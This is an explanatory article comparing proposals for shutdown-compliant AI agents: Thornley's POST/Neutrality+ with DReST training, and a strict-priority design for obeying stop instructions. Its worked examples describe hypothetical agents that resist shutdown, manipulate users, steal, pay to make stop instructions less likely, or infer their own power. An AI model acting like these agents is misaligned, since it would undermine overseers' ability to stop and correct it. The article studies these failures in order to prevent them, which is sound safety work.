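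### What each agent has to learn

Besides the ordinary task reward, DReST needs only a record of how long each run lasted, so nobody has to decide which actions count as resisting shutdown. Thornley considers this the main advantage of POST, because that judgment depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids shutdown by doing good work.

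An agent with strict priority has to recognise whether it is following the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues show how this can fail if the agent learns everything from people's comparisons. If the data don't record which instruction the person had given, the agent learns to favour shutting down or staying on, whichever was more common. If the data record the instruction but contain too few examples, the agent may obey during some tasks and not others. They recommend building in the top entry and learning only the utilities for the task, but leave open how to implement this.

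They also assume that people may make mistakes about the task but not about whether they want the agent to shut down. They consider "shut down when told" much clearer than a rule such as "do not kill", and think other safeguards can deal with the consequences of a shutdown, as when a qualified pilot takes over after an autopilot switches off.

### When shutdown is only probable

If someone has told the paperclip agent to stop, both designs give the right result in Thornley's example. The POST agent allows shutdown because resisting costs a paperclip at each length. The agent with strict priority compares the chances of doing as instructed, 0.9 and 0.1, and also allows shutdown. (Because any difference in this chance comes before the task, it could also sacrifice a great deal of work over a tiny difference, as in the earlier cases of strict priority.)

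The designs differ even before anyone gives a stop instruction. Suppose the agent can give up one paperclip to make the instruction less likely, with the same numbers as before. An agent with strict priority would obey whatever instruction came, so both options have a first entry of 1. The choice then depends on the task, and the agent gives up the paperclip because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent would not. The strict-priority result assumes that the agent uses the same utilities before and after the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues did not model time, and they acknowledge that an agent might accept a loss now to influence the button later.

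The same indifference to how long it runs can make a neutral agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by legal work or $2 by stealing. It has a 99 per cent chance of staying on and earning another $100 if it works legally, and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But stealing earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals.

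| Choice | Maximises expected total | POST agent (neutral) | Strict priority for the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or resist after a stop instruction | Resist | Allow | Allow |
| Pay to make a stop instruction less likely | Pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Work or steal | Work | Steal | Work |

The last two rows show why it is hard to get both choices right. A preference for running longer can lead an agent to work honestly because stealing would get it shut down, but it can also lead an agent to spend resources to avoid a stop instruction. POST removes that preference, even in cases where people would want the agent to have it.

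Thornley replies that people can shut down a reckless neutral agent and retrain it. If they lower the utility of the stolen money from 2 to 0, the agent chooses to work whether shutdown comes early or late. The damage from its first mistakes may remain, but the agent does not prevent people from correcting it.

Neutral agents violate independence, so they can also gain by making commitments before they learn new information. Suppose an agent will have earned $2 before a possible early shutdown. It has a 0.5 chance of running longer and earning nothing more, a 0.1 chance of running longer and earning another $3, and a 0.4 chance of shutting down early. Its average total given a late shutdown is therefore $2.50. If it could commit in advance to making early shutdown less likely when the $3 is available, so that the 0.1 and 0.4 chances swapped, that average would rise to about $3.33. The average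 given an early shutdown would still be $2.

A neutral agent would make this commitment if doing so cost nothing. Thornley answers that commitments use up resources. If this one cost $1, the sum of the two averages would be about 3.33 with the commitment and 4.5 without it, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ would decline. Designers therefore have to make sure such commitments are expensive.

A harder case arises when staying on gives the agent evidence about its own abilities. In Thornley's example, an agent that has resisted and is still running concludes that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the second time step instead of two. Allowing shutdown gives totals of 1 and 3 for early and late shutdown, while resisting gives 0 and 10. Resisting now yields fewer paperclips only if shutdown is early, and under Neutrality+ the agent prefers it by 10 to 4. Thornley expects such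 an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because still running after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so it would have almost no effect on its chance of shutdown. This is a prediction about what agents will believe, and the theorems do not guarantee it.

### The cost in useful work

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it makes agents less useful. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 3, an agent that always presses the button can collect 3 per run, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5 at best. Both can get a perfect score for usefulness, because the score is based only on how much the agent collects out of the maximum for the run length it chose. If the longer run offered 100 instead of 3, the agent that presses half the time would average at most 51 instead of 100. With two lengths and an even split, an agent can lose up to half of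 what it could have collected, and with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay his taxes because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail, even though not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards, but this does not help a user who does have that preference.

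A deployed agent would not necessarily choose at random between short and long runs, since Neutrality+ ranks almost all of its real options. People can also keep a useful agent running themselves. They lose out when the agent could have kept its work going legitimately, for example by giving nobody a reason to stop it.

Strict priority does not have this drawback when the instruction is clear and the agent is certain to follow it successfully. All the obedient options then tie on the first entry, and the agent chooses the best one for the task. The drawback appears when the agent might fail to follow the instruction. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, an instruction to stay on has the same priority as an instruction to shut down. An assistant told to stay on would therefore put off every backup if doing so made an accidental crash slightly less likely.

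### Further training

Developers usually keep training an agent after its first version, and this could remove the gaps in its preferences. Ordinary rewards threaten those gaps more directly than money pumps do, since an agent can avoid money pumps by keeping to a plan. The default agents in the grid learned to press the button almost every time because longer runs earned more reward, and a POST agent might learn the same if its later training dropped the DReST discount. The published experiments do not show how quickly this would happen.

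Strict priority should survive new training on the task if the top entry is a separate part of the agent that this training cannot change. If a single network learns both entries from one reward, that reward sets a finite exchange rate between obeying and working, and a large enough reward for the task can again outweigh the instruction. Thornley points out that people can keep correcting a neutral agent's other preferences, so they only have to get POST right at first. An agent that reliably obeyed a shutdown instruction would also let people keep correcting its preferences.

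Designers could also combine the two ideas. Benavoli and colleagues note that lists of utilities can include incomplete preferences, so an agent could put the instruction first and still have no preference between lengths. Thornley regards POST as a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown. Even a weak aversion would help, because it makes resisting a worse option for the agent in more situations, and a neutral agent does not accept a worse option to run longer.
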